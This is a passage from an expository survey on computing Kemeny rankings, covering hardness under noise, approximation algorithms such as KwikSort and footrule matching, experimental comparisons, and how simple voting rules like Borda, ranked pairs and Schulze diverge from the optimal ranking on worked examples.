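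Most of the real elections were easy to solve. Phung and Hamel ran their method on the complete rankings in the PrefLib library with at least 20 candidates, leaving out elections that the extended Condorcet criterion alone splits into groups of one or two. This left about 5,300 elections with up to 1,080 candidates, and the method solved all but four within 300 seconds. They also ran the baseline on the 3,845 elections in which the criterion left no group larger than 200. In the hardest category, 199 elections with more than 160 candidates and an estimated dispersion above 0.9, their method solved the integer programme in 1.7 seconds on average and the baseline in 19. They did not run the baseline on the elections with larger groups because it exceeded the time limit too often.

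These results are strong evidence that exact solutions can be computed for most collected rankings with hundreds of candidates. However, the elections in PrefLib are a convenience sample, and many of the long lists in this test had only about a dozen voters.

### Is the hardness only a worst case?

The hardness proofs rely on contrived ballots, so hard elections might be rare, and small random changes to the ballots might make them easy to solve. This happens with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programmes. It takes exponential time on specially constructed inputs, but Spielman and Teng showed that slight random changes to any input make it fast on average. Their approach, smoothed analysis, measures the expected running time after adding random noise to an input chosen by an adversary.

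Xia and Zheng applied this approach to Kemeny's rule. The adversary chooses a central ranking for each voter, and the voter's ballot is drawn at random from a distribution around it, such as Mallows' model. They proved that no algorithm runs in polynomial expected time on such elections unless NP equals RP, the class of problems that a fast randomised method can solve with a limited chance of missing a "yes". The same result holds for Slater's rule. Most theorists believe that NP and RP differ.

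The proof uses a large number of voters to overcome the noise. Given a hard feedback arc set problem, the adversary chooses the central rankings so that the expected margins match the arrows of the graph. These margins grow in proportion to the number of voters, while the random fluctuations grow only as its square root. With about m^11 voters, the fluctuations are too small to change which rankings are best. A fast algorithm for the noisy election would then solve the original graph problem with probability above one half.

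For 100 candidates, m^11 is 10^22 voters. So the theorem refutes the idea that noise by itself makes Kemeny's rule easy, but it doesn't show that elections with realistic numbers of voters are hard. The result also depends on the definition of "fast under noise". Xia and Zheng showed that even trying all m! rankings counts as fast under Bläser and Manthey's looser definition, which allows exponential running times when the noise is small. They take this as a sign that the definition doesn't suit voting.

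A sequel, *Beyond the Worst Case* (Xia and Zheng, 2022), studies an even noisier model, in which each voter casts a ballot chosen by the adversary with a small probability and otherwise a completely random one. The Kemeny score question remains hard even when almost all the ballots are random, but computing Dodgson scores becomes easy. Among very many random ballots, each rival stands directly above a given candidate on plenty of them, so the candidate can gain each missing vote with a single swap, and the covering problem that makes Dodgson's rule hard never arises.

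Finding a Kemeny ranking is easier when all the voters' ballots scatter around the same ranking. Braverman and Mossel (2009) proved in *Sorting from Noisy Information* that if the ballots come from Mallows' model with a single central ranking, a computer can find a Kemeny ranking in polynomial time with high probability. The running time approaches linear in m as the number of voters grows.

Their algorithm first sorts the candidates by average position, which is Borda's ranking. With high probability, this puts every candidate within a small multiple of log m places of its true position. The harder part of the proof shows that the Kemeny ranking is just as close to the true order. The algorithm therefore only has to search rankings in which no candidate moves more than k places from the starting order, where k is a small multiple of log m.

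Dynamic programming then finds the best ranking by cutting the list into halves, quarters and so on. For each stretch of the list, it is uncertain only whether the 4k candidates near the two ends belong, so at most 2^(4k) different sets can fill the stretch. The total time is proportional to m × k² × 2^(6k), which is polynomial in m because k is a multiple of log m.

The two theorems don't conflict, because the voters share a central ranking in one, while the adversary gives them different ones in the other. When voters share a central ranking, each additional ballot makes the true order clearer, but different central rankings can produce majority cycles that persist however many people vote. Xia and Zheng also proved that if the different central rankings are close enough together and the ballots stay close enough to them, the algorithm with the factor 16^d is fast with high probability.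 But for 100 candidates, this result needs on the order of 100 million voters, and the average ballot can differ from its central ranking by only about one swap or less.

Even with a shared central ranking, some elections are hard to solve in practice. Braverman and Mossel's time bound contains a constant factor that grows like 2 raised to a multiple of 1/β², where β is minus the natural logarithm of the dispersion. At a dispersion of 0.9, 1/β² is about 90. At 0.98 it is about 2,450, so the bound is useless for any realistic number of candidates. The four artificial elections that Phung and Hamel could not solve within 300 seconds had a dispersion of 0.98 and only five voters each.

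## How close do fast approximation algorithms come?

Exact solvers sometimes run out of time, and some uses allow very little. A website that combines results from several search engines, for example, has to answer while the user waits. A fast approximation algorithm can provide a ranking in time, though possibly one with a somewhat higher Kemeny score than the best ranking. The algorithm's approximation ratio is a guaranteed upper bound on its score divided by the lowest possible score, so an algorithm with ratio 2 never scores more than twice the optimum.

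The strength of that guarantee depends on the election. In the 21-voter example the scores run from 24 for ABC to 39 for CBA, so every ranking is within a factor of 2 of the best. A ratio of 11/7 excludes only CBA. A ratio of 4/3 allows scores up to 32, which leaves ABC, BCA and BAC.

### Copying one of the ballots

The simplest method is to score every ballot as if it were the result and choose the one with the lowest score. With n voters, that score is at most 2 − 2/n times the lowest possible score, OPT. To prove this, let d_j be the distance between voter j's ballot and some Kemeny ranking, so that all the d_j add up to OPT. By the triangle inequality, the distance between ballots i and j is at most d_i + d_j. Summing over the other n − 1 voters, ballot j's score is at most OPT + (n − 2) × d_j. Since d_j averages OPT/n, the average ballot score is at most (2 − 2/n) × OPT, and the lowest-scoring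 ballot does at least as well as the average.

Some elections reach this bound. If ten voters rank 20 candidates in the same order, except that each voter swaps a different pair of adjacent candidates, the shared order scores 10. Each ballot scores 18, because it differs by two swaps from each of the other nine, so the ratio is 1.8. The same example with three voters gives a ratio of only 4/3.

The proof also shows that the expected score of a ballot drawn at random obeys the same bound. In the 21-voter example, the best ballot is ABC, which is optimal, and a random ballot scores 26.7 on average. A random ballot is easy to keep up to date as votes come in. *Efficient Dynamic Rank Aggregation* (Alimi, Mehrabiun and Zarei, 2025) uses a standard sampling method for this. When the k-th ballot arrives, it replaces the stored one with probability 1/k, so every ballot received so far is equally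 likely to be the one stored.

### Counting places instead of pairs

The Spearman footrule is another distance between rankings. It adds up how many places each candidate moves from one ranking to the other. Between ABC and BCA, A moves two places and B and C move one each, so the footrule distance is 4, while the Kendall tau distance is 2.

Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved in 1977 that the footrule distance is at least the Kendall tau distance and at most twice that distance. The upper limit holds because swapping two neighbouring candidates moves each by one place, which changes the footrule distance by at most 2.

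The lower limit follows from assigning each pair that changes order to one of its two candidates. When i falls from above j to below it, the pair is assigned to i if i lands at or below j's starting place. Otherwise j passes i's final place on its way up, and the pair is assigned to j. No candidate is assigned more pairs than the number of places it moves, so the number of pairs that change order is at most the total number of places moved.

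The ranking with the smallest total footrule distance to the ballots therefore has ratio 2. Its Kemeny score is at most its footrule total. That total is at most the footrule total of a Kemeny ranking, which is at most 2 × OPT.

Unlike the Kemeny ranking, this ranking is easy to compute. The cost of putting a candidate in a certain place doesn't depend on where the others stand, so one can list all the costs in advance. For the 21 voters they are:

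| Candidate | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 17 | 22 |
| B | 17 | 12 | 25 |
| C | 26 | 13 | 16 |

The task is now to give each candidate a different place at the lowest total cost. This is the minimum-cost matching problem, which can be solved in polynomial time. Here the best ranking is ABC, with a total cost of 20 + 12 + 16 = 48.

Matching is slow for an approximation algorithm, and it has to be rerun from scratch with every new ballot. Alimi and colleagues use a faster approximation that counts how many ballots rank each candidate in the top half, splits the candidates into two halves on that basis, and then divides each half in the same way. Each update takes time proportional to m log m, regardless of how many ballots have already arrived. In their tests, the resulting rankings came close to the lowest footrule total.

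### Sorting by majority

Ailon (2006), in *Studies in Algorithms*, presents KwikSort, which Ailon developed with Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman. It is the sorting algorithm quicksort with majority votes in place of numerical comparisons. KwikSort picks a random candidate as the pivot, puts the candidates who beat the pivot above it and the rest below, and then sorts each group the same way.

In the 21-voter example, the first pivot determines the result. If it is A, C goes above it and B below, giving CAB and a score of 34. Pivot B gives ABC and a score of 24, and pivot C gives BCA and a score of 26. The average score is 28, and the optimum is 24.

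Ailon proves that the expected score is at most 2 × OPT by examining the pairs for which KwikSort overrides the majority. This happens only when x beats the pivot p and goes above it, y loses to p and goes below it, but y beats x. The three candidates then form a majority cycle. As long as all three are in the same group, each is equally likely to become the pivot first, so each of the three majorities is equally likely to be the one overridden.

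On an overridden pair, KwikSort's ranking disagrees with every voter in the majority. Each of the n voters agrees with one or two of the three majorities in a cycle, so the majorities total at most 2n votes and the minorities at least n. An overridden pair therefore adds at most 2n/3 disagreements on average. Even the best ranking must disagree with at least the minority on every pair, which averages at least n/3 voters over the same three pairs. On all other pairs, KwikSort disagrees only with the minority, which is the fewest voters possible. On average, KwikSort therefore has at most twice as many disagreements as the best ranking on the overridden pairs, and no more on the rest.

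KwikSort and the random ballot have different weaknesses. If a share q of the n voters is in the minority on some pair, a random ballot adds 2q(1 − q) × n to the score for that pair on average. This is almost twice the size of the minority when the pair is nearly unanimous, but barely more than the minority when the pair is close. On a nearly unanimous pair, KwikSort adds only the size of the minority unless a cycle interferes, and every cycle includes at least one fairly close majority. Running both and keeping the better result has an expected ratio of 11/7, or about 1.57. Ailon proves this by showing that 3/7 of KwikSort's expected score plus 4/7 of the random ballot's is at most 11/7 × OPT, since the lower of two scores cannot exceed a weighted average of them. The worst case for the analysis is a cycle with one tie and two majorities of 75 percent.

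For three voters, the same argument gives an approximation ratio of 6/5. So although Peters proved that the problem is NP-hard even with three voters, a fast algorithm can get within 20 percent of the best score.

### Rounding a linear programme

A ratio of 4/3 requires more information than the majorities provide. Ailon, Charikar and Newman get this information from the fractions x_ab that solve the linear programme described earlier. Their rounding algorithm again picks a random pivot b, but it places each other candidate a above b with probability x_ab. If x_ab is 0.7, a goes above b seven times out of ten.

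This method has a ratio of 2 on its own, like KwikSort, but reaches 4/3 together with the random ballot. The proof compares the disagreement with the ballots for every group of three candidates, and reduces to an inequality in six numbers: the vote shares and the fractions for the three pairs. It also shows that the linear programme's lower bound on the Kemeny score is always at least three quarters of the true minimum.

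In practice, rounding is seldom needed. The linear programme alone was enough for all the web-search problems Ali and Meila tested, but solving it took hundreds of times longer than running the best heuristics.

### Within any fixed percentage

In theory, one can do much better than 4/3. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy describe a polynomial-time approximation scheme, a family of algorithms that includes one with a ratio of 1 + ε for every ε above zero. Their scheme treats elections where the best ranking conflicts with many voter preferences differently from those where it conflicts with few.

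If even the best ranking disagrees with a sizeable share of all the votes, a known sampling method is enough. Its error is at most a small fraction β of all votes on all pairs, so it is also small compared with the number of disagreements in the best ranking.

If the best ranking has a low score, the scheme relies on all good rankings being similar. When two rankings differ on a pair, each of the n voters disagrees with one of them, so the pair adds n to the sum of their scores. Two rankings with low scores can therefore differ on only a few pairs, and by the Diaconis–Graham inequality most candidates have nearly the same position in both. The scheme starts from a ranking whose score is within a constant factor of the best, moves single candidates until no move lowers the score, and cuts the ranking at a random point in the middle third. Only a few candidates can be on the wrong side of the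 cut, so ranking the two parts separately by the same procedure adds little to the score.

A candidate on the wrong side could still add a lot to the score if it belonged at the very top, since it might have to pass hundreds of others. The single-candidate moves prevent this. Moving the candidate to the top of the starting ranking doesn't lower that ranking's score, and moving it down from the top of the best ranking doesn't lower the best score. Its victories and defeats against the candidates in between must therefore roughly balance, so its position among them has little effect on the score.

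The result shows what is possible in principle, but the algorithm is too slow to use. Although its running time is polynomial in m, with a leading term of m⁶/ε, the constants are doubly exponential in 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the formula for β gives about 10^−111, and the sampling method takes a number of steps that grows like 2 to the power 1/β², which has more than 10^200 digits. In any realistic election, an error that small is less than a single vote, so the sampling step would have to find the exact optimum.

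Later work has reduced the running time. *An Efficient Semi-Streaming PTAS for Tournament Feedback Arc Set with Few Passes* (Baweja, Jia and Woodruff, 2021) gives a scheme for tournaments whose running time is only singly exponential in a power of 1/ε, and which reads the arrows in a few passes without storing them all. Unless P equals NP, no scheme can run in time polynomial in both 1/ε and the size of the election, because it could then find an exactly optimal ranking in polynomial time by making ε small enough. For example, with 1,000 voters and 50 candidates, scores are whole numbers no greater than 1,225,000, so a ranking within one part in two million of the optimum would be exactly optimal.

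A scheme of this kind can already reach any ratio above 1, so there was no better ratio left to prove in 2025 or 2026. The papers from those years by Alimi and colleagues and by Phung and Hamel instead prove weaker ratios for algorithms that run quickly or satisfy extra conditions.

### Why the score is easier to approximate than the overrides

No such scheme exists for feedback arc sets in general directed graphs, unless P equals NP. Getting below a ratio of about 1.36 is NP-hard, and the best ratio that Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy cite grows like log m × log log m. Many pairs of points in a general graph have no arrow between them, so two very different rankings can both be good. If a graph falls into two halves with no arrows between them, either half can go on top, or the two can alternate, without adding any disagreements. We therefore can't infer from a good ranking where the best one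 puts each point. In a tournament every pair has an arrow, and in an election every pair has n votes, which is why the scheme works there when the best ranking has few disagreements.

This is consistent with McGarvey's construction, which turns any directed graph into an election, because the Kemeny scores in these elections contain a large constant. With m candidates and q arrows, every ranking scores at least q × (m(m − 1)/2 − 1), and overriding every majority would add only 2q. With 100 candidates, even the worst ranking is within 0.05 percent of the best, so approximating the score is trivial. But the margin cost is twice the number of overridden arrows, so getting within a factor of 1.36 of the lowest margin cost is NP-hard.

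The same gap appears in ordinary elections. In the 21-voter example, BAC scores 29, which is 21 percent above the optimum of 24, but its margin cost is 8, which is 167 percent above the optimum's 3. The percentages differ because the scores include 21 disagreements that no ranking can avoid, while the margin costs exclude them. With 100 random ballots, a pair splits about 54 to 46 on average, so a random ranking scores only about 9 percent more than the sum of the minorities. A score within a few percent of the optimum is therefore weak evidence of quality when voters are deeply divided.

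This difficulty does not arise when all margins are equal and no pair ties, so the approximation scheme also works for Slater's rule. For that rule, Ailon proves expected approximation ratios of 3 for KwikSort and 5/2 for the rounding algorithm.

### Repairing a ranking by swapping neighbours

Most of these algorithms can violate the Condorcet criterion. An algorithm that returns a single ballot as its result, for instance, may place the Condorcet winner anywhere. Dwork and colleagues therefore proposed local Kemenization, a repair that works on the output of any method.

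The procedure takes the candidates from the given ranking one at a time, starting at the top, and adds each to the bottom of a new list. The new candidate then moves up as long as a majority prefers it to the candidate directly above it. Given BAC in the 21-voter example, the procedure moves A above B, because A beats B, and leaves C at the bottom, because B beats C. The result is ABC, and the score falls from 29 to 24.

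After the repair, no candidate loses to the one directly below it. This is enough to satisfy the extended Condorcet criterion, by the earlier argument about swapping neighbours. In the example with the fourth candidate, counting first places might give DABC. The repair moves A, B and C past D in turn, which gives ABCD.

Every swap lowers the score by the majority's margin, so the repair never makes a ranking worse. It also changes the order of two candidates only if a majority supports the change. Dwork and colleagues prove that exactly one ranking has these properties at every stage, so the top 100 of the repaired list, for example, depend only on how the original list ordered its own top 100. MacIver's blog post *Rank aggregation basics* describes the method as an ordinary insertion sort and explains its use on Hammer Principle, a website that combined its users' opinions into rankings.

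The repaired ranking can still be bad. The procedure leaves CAB unchanged, with its score of 34. A worse case has ten voters with the ballot cdab, ten with dbca and one with abcd. In the ranking abcd, each candidate beats the next by 11 to 10, so there is nothing to repair. Yet 20 of the 21 voters put both c and d above a, and abcd scores 90 while cdab scores 34. In similar examples with more candidates and voters, the ratio between the two scores can grow without limit.

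A stronger search moves one candidate at a time to whatever place lowers the score most, however far away. From abcd, it first moves a to the bottom, which gives bcda, and then b to the bottom, which gives cdab, the optimum. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy use this kind of move in their scheme.

### Ranking by a random walk

Dwork and colleagues also tried four methods based on Markov chains, which are random processes whose next step depends only on the current state. The most successful was MC4, in which a walker starts on one candidate and repeatedly picks another at random. If a majority prefers the new candidate, the walker moves there, and otherwise it stays put. MC4 ranks the candidates by the share of time the walker spends on each in the long run.

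Copeland's rule ranks candidates by how many opponents they beat. MC4 also takes into account which opponents they beat. In the earlier four-candidate example, A beats B, B beats C and D, C beats A and D, and D beats A. Under Copeland's rule, B and C tie with two wins each, and A and D tie with one. Under MC4, the walker spends 40 percent of the time on B, 30 on C, 20 on A and 10 on D. A ranks above D because A's only win is over B, where the walker spends the most time.

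MC4 uses the direction of each majority and ignores its margin. In the 21-voter example, the walker goes round the cycle and spends a third of the time on each candidate, which gives a three-way tie. In the four-candidate example, MC4's ranking, BCAD, overrides margins of 5 + 3 = 8, while the best ranking, BCDA, overrides only 5. Local Kemenization produces the best ranking here by swapping A and D, because D beats A.

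### What happened on real searches

Dwork and colleagues tested their methods on several dozen queries, such as "lyme disease" and "vintage cars", with the top 100 results of seven search engines. The lists overlapped very little. On average, 284 pages appeared in only one engine's list and fewer than two appeared in all seven. For each method, they measured the share of pairs in an engine's list that the combined ranking reversed, averaged over the engines:

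| Method | Pairs reversed | After local Kemenization |
|---|---|---|
| Borda's rule | 22.1% | 21.4% |
| MC1 | 13.3% | 13.0% |
| MC2 | 13.1% | 12.8% |
| MC3 | 11.6% | 11.4% |
| Scaled footrule | 11.2% | 11.1% |
| MC4 | 10.5% | 10.4% |

The scaled footrule is footrule matching with places adjusted for the length of each list. MC1 through MC4 are random walks over pages. MC1 and MC2 move to pages that some engine ranked higher than the current one. MC3, which is related to Borda's rule, checks one randomly chosen engine before each move, while MC4 uses the majority preference among the engines.

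MC4 reversed fewer than half as many pairs as Borda's rule, and local Kemenization improved the results by one to three percent. Dwork and colleagues did not compute the optimum, so these figures don't show how close the methods came to it. The comparison with Borda's rule is also weak because the rule needs a score for every page that an engine did not list, and the engines' lists overlapped so little that most of its input was guesswork.

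Ali and Meila avoided both problems by completing the lists and computing the true optimum. In their comparison, Borda's rule did much better and MC4 much worse. Local search with single-candidate moves clearly performed best. On the web searches, it came within 0.05 percent of the lowest score on average and ran 100 to 1,000 times faster than the exact solver. At least half of the runs found the optimum, so Ali and Meila suggest several runs from different starting rankings. If each run succeeds half the time, independently of the others, the chance that five runs all fail is 1 in 32.

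Beam search, which builds a ranking from the top down and keeps only the most promising partial rankings, came closest to local search. Its scores on the web searches were about 0.06 percent higher than those of local search. On each query it either found the optimum or did worse than nearly all the local searches. It did best on the longest lists. Starting local search from the result of a small beam search was the most competitive combination overall.

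Few other methods were accurate enough to justify their running time. KwikSort, MC4 and footrule matching were often about as slow as local search and had higher (worse) scores. Borda's rule was the best choice when speed mattered most, and Copeland's rule was somewhat slower and somewhat more accurate. *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking* gives inconsistent figures for the loss of accuracy with Borda's rule. One passage reports that Borda's score was at most 2.5 percent above the optimum in all the experiments, but the conclusion refers to possible improvements of up to 10 or 12 percent.

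Local search never raises the score, so it keeps the approximation guarantee of the ranking it starts from. Starting it from the better of KwikSort's result and a random ballot gives an expected ratio of at most 11/7, and in practice the result is probably very close to the optimum.

### When some pairs are fixed in advance

Sometimes certain pairs must appear in a fixed order, whatever the voters prefer. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) gives an example from biology, where the "voters" are noisy laboratory tests that rank genes or proteins. If researchers later learn that one step of a process must come before another, they would rather correct the old rankings than repeat expensive experiments. The task is to find the ranking with the lowest Kemeny score among those that keep the fixed pairs in the required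 order.

Two of their algorithms adapt simple rules. One counts majority wins, as in Copeland's rule, but treats each fixed pair as a win for the candidate who must rank higher. Its ratio is 4, the same as Copeland's rule without fixed pairs. The other adds up vote shares, as in Borda's rule, and counts each fixed pair as a unanimous vote. Its ratio is 5, which matches the bound Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra proved for the version without fixed pairs.

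Both can produce a ranking that violates the required conditions. Suppose the weakest of five candidates, who loses to everyone, must rank above the strongest, who beats everyone. Fixing that pair's result gives the weakest candidate one win and leaves the strongest with three, so the strongest still ranks higher.

The other two algorithms prevent this by solving a linear programme with the fixed pairs built in. One then ranks each candidate a by the sum of its fractions x_ac over all other candidates c, and the other rounds the fractions to 0 or 1 before adding them. If a must rank above b, then x_ab is 1, and the rule against circles implies that x_ac is at least as large as x_bc for every other c. The sum for a is therefore at least 1 greater than the sum for b, so a always ranks higher. The approximation ratio is 4 without rounding and 8 with it.

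The same paper tests a different method on elections without fixed pairs. The method first determines as many pairs as it can with the pair-fixing rules described earlier. If a remaining group is too large for an exact solver, the method cuts it into smaller pieces anyway and ranks each piece exactly. For each setting, Phung and Hamel drew 100 elections with 50 candidates from Mallows' model with a dispersion of 0.9, and they limited pieces to 16 candidates. With 20 voters, one version of the method found a Kemeny ranking in all 100 elections, while an older method that uses only the extended Condorcet criterion did so in 50. With five voters, the two methods did so in 26 and 22 elections, respectively.

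## How do the simple rules work, and where do they depart from the best ranking?

The approximation algorithms aim at the Kemeny ranking and sometimes miss it. Simpler voting rules follow a logic of their own, and a person can apply most of them with pencil and paper. An election with 28 voters and four candidates is enough to show how six of them work and why they disagree with Kemeny's rule:

| Voters | Ballot |
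|---|---|
| 7 | a b c d |
| 4 | a b d c |
| 9 | b d c a |
| 8 | c d a b |

Here a beats b by 10, b beats c and d by 12 each, c and d each beat a by 6, and c beats d by 2. As in the earlier four-candidate example, a, b and c form a majority cycle, and so do a, b and d. Overriding a's victory over b breaks both cycles and overrides a total margin of 10. A ranking that keeps a above b must override another majority in each cycle, for a total margin of at least 6 + 6 = 12. The only Kemeny ranking is therefore b, c, d, a. The minorities add up to 60, and the overridden margin adds 10, so its Kemeny score is 70.

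### Six rules

Plurality ranks the candidates by their number of first places. Here a has 11, b has 9, c has 8 and d has none, so the ranking is a, b, c, d. Plurality is the only one of the six rules whose result can't be worked out from the margins alone. If three voters who rank the candidates cdab and three who rank them in the reverse order, badc, join the election, every margin stays the same, but b now leads with 12 first places to 11 each for a and c.

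Borda's rule gives a candidate one point for each candidate ranked lower on a ballot. The totals are 49 for b, 41 for a, 40 for c and 38 for d. Adding up each candidate's pairwise margins produces the same order, with 14 for b, −2 for a, −4 for c and −8 for d.

Copeland's rule ranks candidates by how many head-to-head contests they win. It ties b with c at two wins each and a with d at one each. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes a version in which a tied contest counts as half a win.

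Minimax ranks candidates by the size of their worst defeat, smallest first. The worst defeat is 6 for a, 10 for b, and 12 for both c and d, so a wins, b is second, and c and d tie.

Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, goes through the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest and locks in each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already locked. Here it locks b over c, b over d and a over b. It skips c over a and d over a, because each would complete a cycle, and then locks c over d. The result is a, b, c, d.

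Schulze's rule compares chains of majorities. A chain is as strong as its weakest majority, and x ranks above y if the strongest chain from x to y is stronger than any chain from y to x. The chain a-b-c has strength 10 and the strongest chain from c to a has strength 6, so a ranks above c. It also ranks above b and d, so a wins, and b comes second. Although c beats d directly, the rule ties them because the strongest chains between them, c-a-b-d and d-a-b-c, both have strength 6.

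| Rule | Ranking | Margin cost | Kemeny score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | b, c, d, a | 10 | 70 |
| Plurality | a, b, c, d | 12 | 72 |
| Ranked pairs | a, b, c, d | 12 | 72 |
| Minimax, Schulze | a, b, then c and d tied | 12 or 14 | 72 or 74 |
| Borda | b, a, c, d | 22 | 82 |
| Copeland | b and c tied, then a and d tied | 10 to 28 | 70 to 88 |

### Why the results differ

Ranked pairs settles the majorities one at a time, and each decision looks reasonable. When it reaches c's victory over a, with a margin of 6, the conflicting majorities have margins of 10 and 12, so it overrides c's victory, the weakest of the three. It then does the same with d's victory over a. The two overridden margins add up to 12, which is more than the margin of 10 in a's victory over b, but that victory is already fixed. Kemeny's rule overrides it instead and keeps the two weaker ones. If ten candidates like c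 and d each beat a by 6 and lost to b by 12, ranked pairs would still put a first, overriding margins that total 60 instead of 10.

Choosing a is defensible if no number of weak majorities should outweigh a strong one. The largest margin that ranked pairs overrides is 6, compared with 10 for Kemeny's rule. Minimax and Schulze's rule also elect a because they don't add up margins either.

Borda's rule does add up the margins, but for each candidate instead of each ranking. Although c and d both beat a, their heavy defeats by b pull their totals below a's. Borda's ranking therefore overrides both of these victories over a, as well as a's victory over b. Overriding only the first two or only the third would have been enough to break the cycles.

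Ranked pairs and Schulze's rule can also disagree with each other. *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (Csar, Lackner and Pichler, 2025) repeats an example by Markus Schulze in which d beats a by only 2, but a beats c by 6 and c beats d by at least 6. Under Schulze's rule, a wins because the chain from a through c to d is stronger than d's direct victory over a. Under ranked pairs, d wins because stronger majorities already put d above b and b above c, so the rule never locks c over d and the chain from a to d is broken.

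Such differences matter when the order decides who gets something. *Making Serial Dictatorships Fair* (2026) studies procedures in which people take turns choosing objects, and uses the objects' priority lists to decide the order. In its example with five people, Copeland's rule orders them 1-2-3-4-5, Borda's 1-2-4-3-5, and Kemeny's 2-1-3-4-5, so only Kemeny's rule lets person 2 choose first.

### The computing effort

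With n = 1,000 voters and m = 50 candidates, a laptop can compute any of these rules in a moment. Plurality takes 1,000 steps, one for each ballot, and Borda's rule takes n × m additions, or 50,000. The other four rules start from the margins, which take 1,225,000 comparisons. Copeland's rule and minimax then each read the table of margins once, which takes about m² steps, or 2,500. For Schulze's rule, a standard method tries each candidate as a possible stop on the way between every other two, which takes about m³ steps, or 125,000. A simple program for ranked pairs searches the locked majorities for a chain before adding each new one, which takes at most about 1.5 million steps.

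The factor m³ makes the computation slow when there are thousands of candidates. Csar and colleagues built an algorithm for Schulze's rule that runs on many processors at once, and tested it on Spotify's daily music charts. With 18,400 candidates, the standard method would need about six trillion steps, but theirs found the winners within minutes. They also proved that finding a ranked-pairs winner is P-complete, even with a fixed order for breaking ties. This means it can be done in polynomial time, but using many processors probably cannot make it much faster.

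Ties can make even simple rules hard. If three voters have the ballots abc, bca and cab, all three margins are 1, and the ranked-pairs winner depends on which majority is considered last. With a fixed tie-breaking order, the winner is unique and easy to find. But as *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) recounts, Markus Brill and Felix Fischer proved that deciding whether a given candidate can win under some way of breaking the ties is NP-complete. This problem is also NP-complete for the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. It becomes easy for that rule when there are few voters, because the candidates without any first places are eliminated immediately, leaving at most as many candidates as voters. For a variant that eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score, Boehmer and colleagues proved the problem NP-hard even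 with eight voters.

### Which rules elect a Condorcet winner?

Copeland's rule, minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule all meet the Condorcet criterion. With m candidates, a Condorcet winner beats m − 1 opponents and every other candidate beats at most m − 2, so the Condorcet winner has the highest Copeland score. Minimax picks the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, and only the Condorcet winner has no defeats. Because it has no defeats, its victories can't complete a cycle, so ranked pairs keeps them all and ranks it first. Under Schulze's rule, it wins because it has a chain of majority victories to every other candidate and none of them has one back to it.

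However, minimax fails the extended Condorcet criterion. In the earlier example, D loses to A, B and C by one vote each. A, B and C form a cycle in which each loses once, A by 3 votes, B by 5 and C by 13. Minimax elects D because its worst defeat is the smallest, even though it loses to every other candidate. The other three rules put D last.

Plurality can miss a Condorcet winner because it counts only first places. Safe and Trusted AI's *Computational Social Choice* (2023) gives a three-candidate example in which the Condorcet winner has the fewest first places, plurality elects a second candidate, and the single transferable vote elects the third.

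Borda's rule uses the whole ballot, but *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (2010) notes that five voters are enough to make it fail. For instance, if three voters rank abc and two rank bca, a beats both b and c by 3 to 2, but Borda's rule puts b first, with seven points to a's six.

No other scale of points can repair this. Dwork and colleagues cite a 1974 result by Young that no method of giving weights to positions satisfies the Condorcet criterion. An example with 81 voters, which goes back to Condorcet, proves it for every scale that values first place above second:

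| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 30 | a b c |
| 1 | a c b |
| 29 | b a c |
| 10 | b c a |
| 10 | c a b |
| 1 | c b a |

Here a beats b by 41 to 40 and c by 60 to 21. But b has 39 first places and 31 second places, while a has 31 first and 39 second, and both have 11 third places. Whatever the weights, b's total exceeds a's by eight times the difference between the weights for first and second place.

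This happens because a cycle of ballots adds equally to every candidate's points but still changes the majority margins. Three voters with the ballots abc, bca and cab put each candidate once in each place, so they add the same number of points to every total. But they also add one vote to a's margin over b, to b's over c and to c's over a. The 81 ballots contain ten such trios and one trio that runs the opposite way (acb, cba, bac). Without these 33 voters, 20 voters with abc and 28 with bac remain, and b beats a by 8. The ten trios add 10 to a's margin over b and the opposite one subtracts 1, so a beats b by one vote among all 81.

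Someone who regards each trio as a perfect tie will conclude that b should win and that the Condorcet criterion is wrong. Kemeny's rule adds up disagreements on pairs, so the trios still affect the result, and a comes first.

Baldwin's rule is a points rule that does meet the Condorcet criterion. It removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score, recounts without that candidate, and repeats. One candidate's margin of victory is another's margin of defeat, so all the candidates' margins add up to zero. A Condorcet winner's margins add up to more than zero, so that candidate never has the lowest score and survives to the end. Among the nine scoring methods that Boehmer and colleagues compared, only Baldwin's rule always puts a Condorcet winner first.

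### How far from the optimum can they fall?

*Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking*, by Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra, proves that Borda's rule has a ratio of 5 by comparing candidates' places in the rankings. For each candidate x, let r(x) be the average number of candidates ranked above x on a ballot. Borda's rule sorts the candidates by r(x).

For any ranking R and any voter, the number of candidates above x in R differs from the number above x on the voter's ballot by at most the number of pairs containing x that R and the voter order differently. Summing over the candidates counts each disagreement twice, once for each member of the pair. After averaging over the n voters, the total difference between the places in R and the numbers r(x) is therefore at most 2/n times the Kemeny score of R.

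This total is at most 2 × OPT/n for a Kemeny ranking, whose score is OPT. It is no larger for Borda's ranking, because sorting by r(x) gives the smallest possible total. By the triangle inequality, the two rankings differ by at most 4 × OPT/n places in total, so they order at most that many pairs differently. Each of these pairs can add at most n to the score, so Borda's score is at most OPT + 4 × OPT = 5 × OPT.

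With ballots, the true worst case may be better than 5. Coppersmith and colleagues found examples with ratios arbitrarily close to 5, but they used match results rather than ballots. Their examples contain cycles in which every contest has a clear-cut result, and voters cannot produce a cycle of unanimous majorities. Ratios close to 2 are easy to construct with ballots. Suppose that 100 voters agree on the order of 99 candidates, but 90 of them put another candidate, a, above all the others and ten put a below them all. On average 9.9 candidates stand above a, so Borda's rule puts a in tenth place at best. That ranking scores 1,710, while the ranking with a on top scores 990. Adding candidates and shrinking the dissenting group brings the ratio closer to 2.

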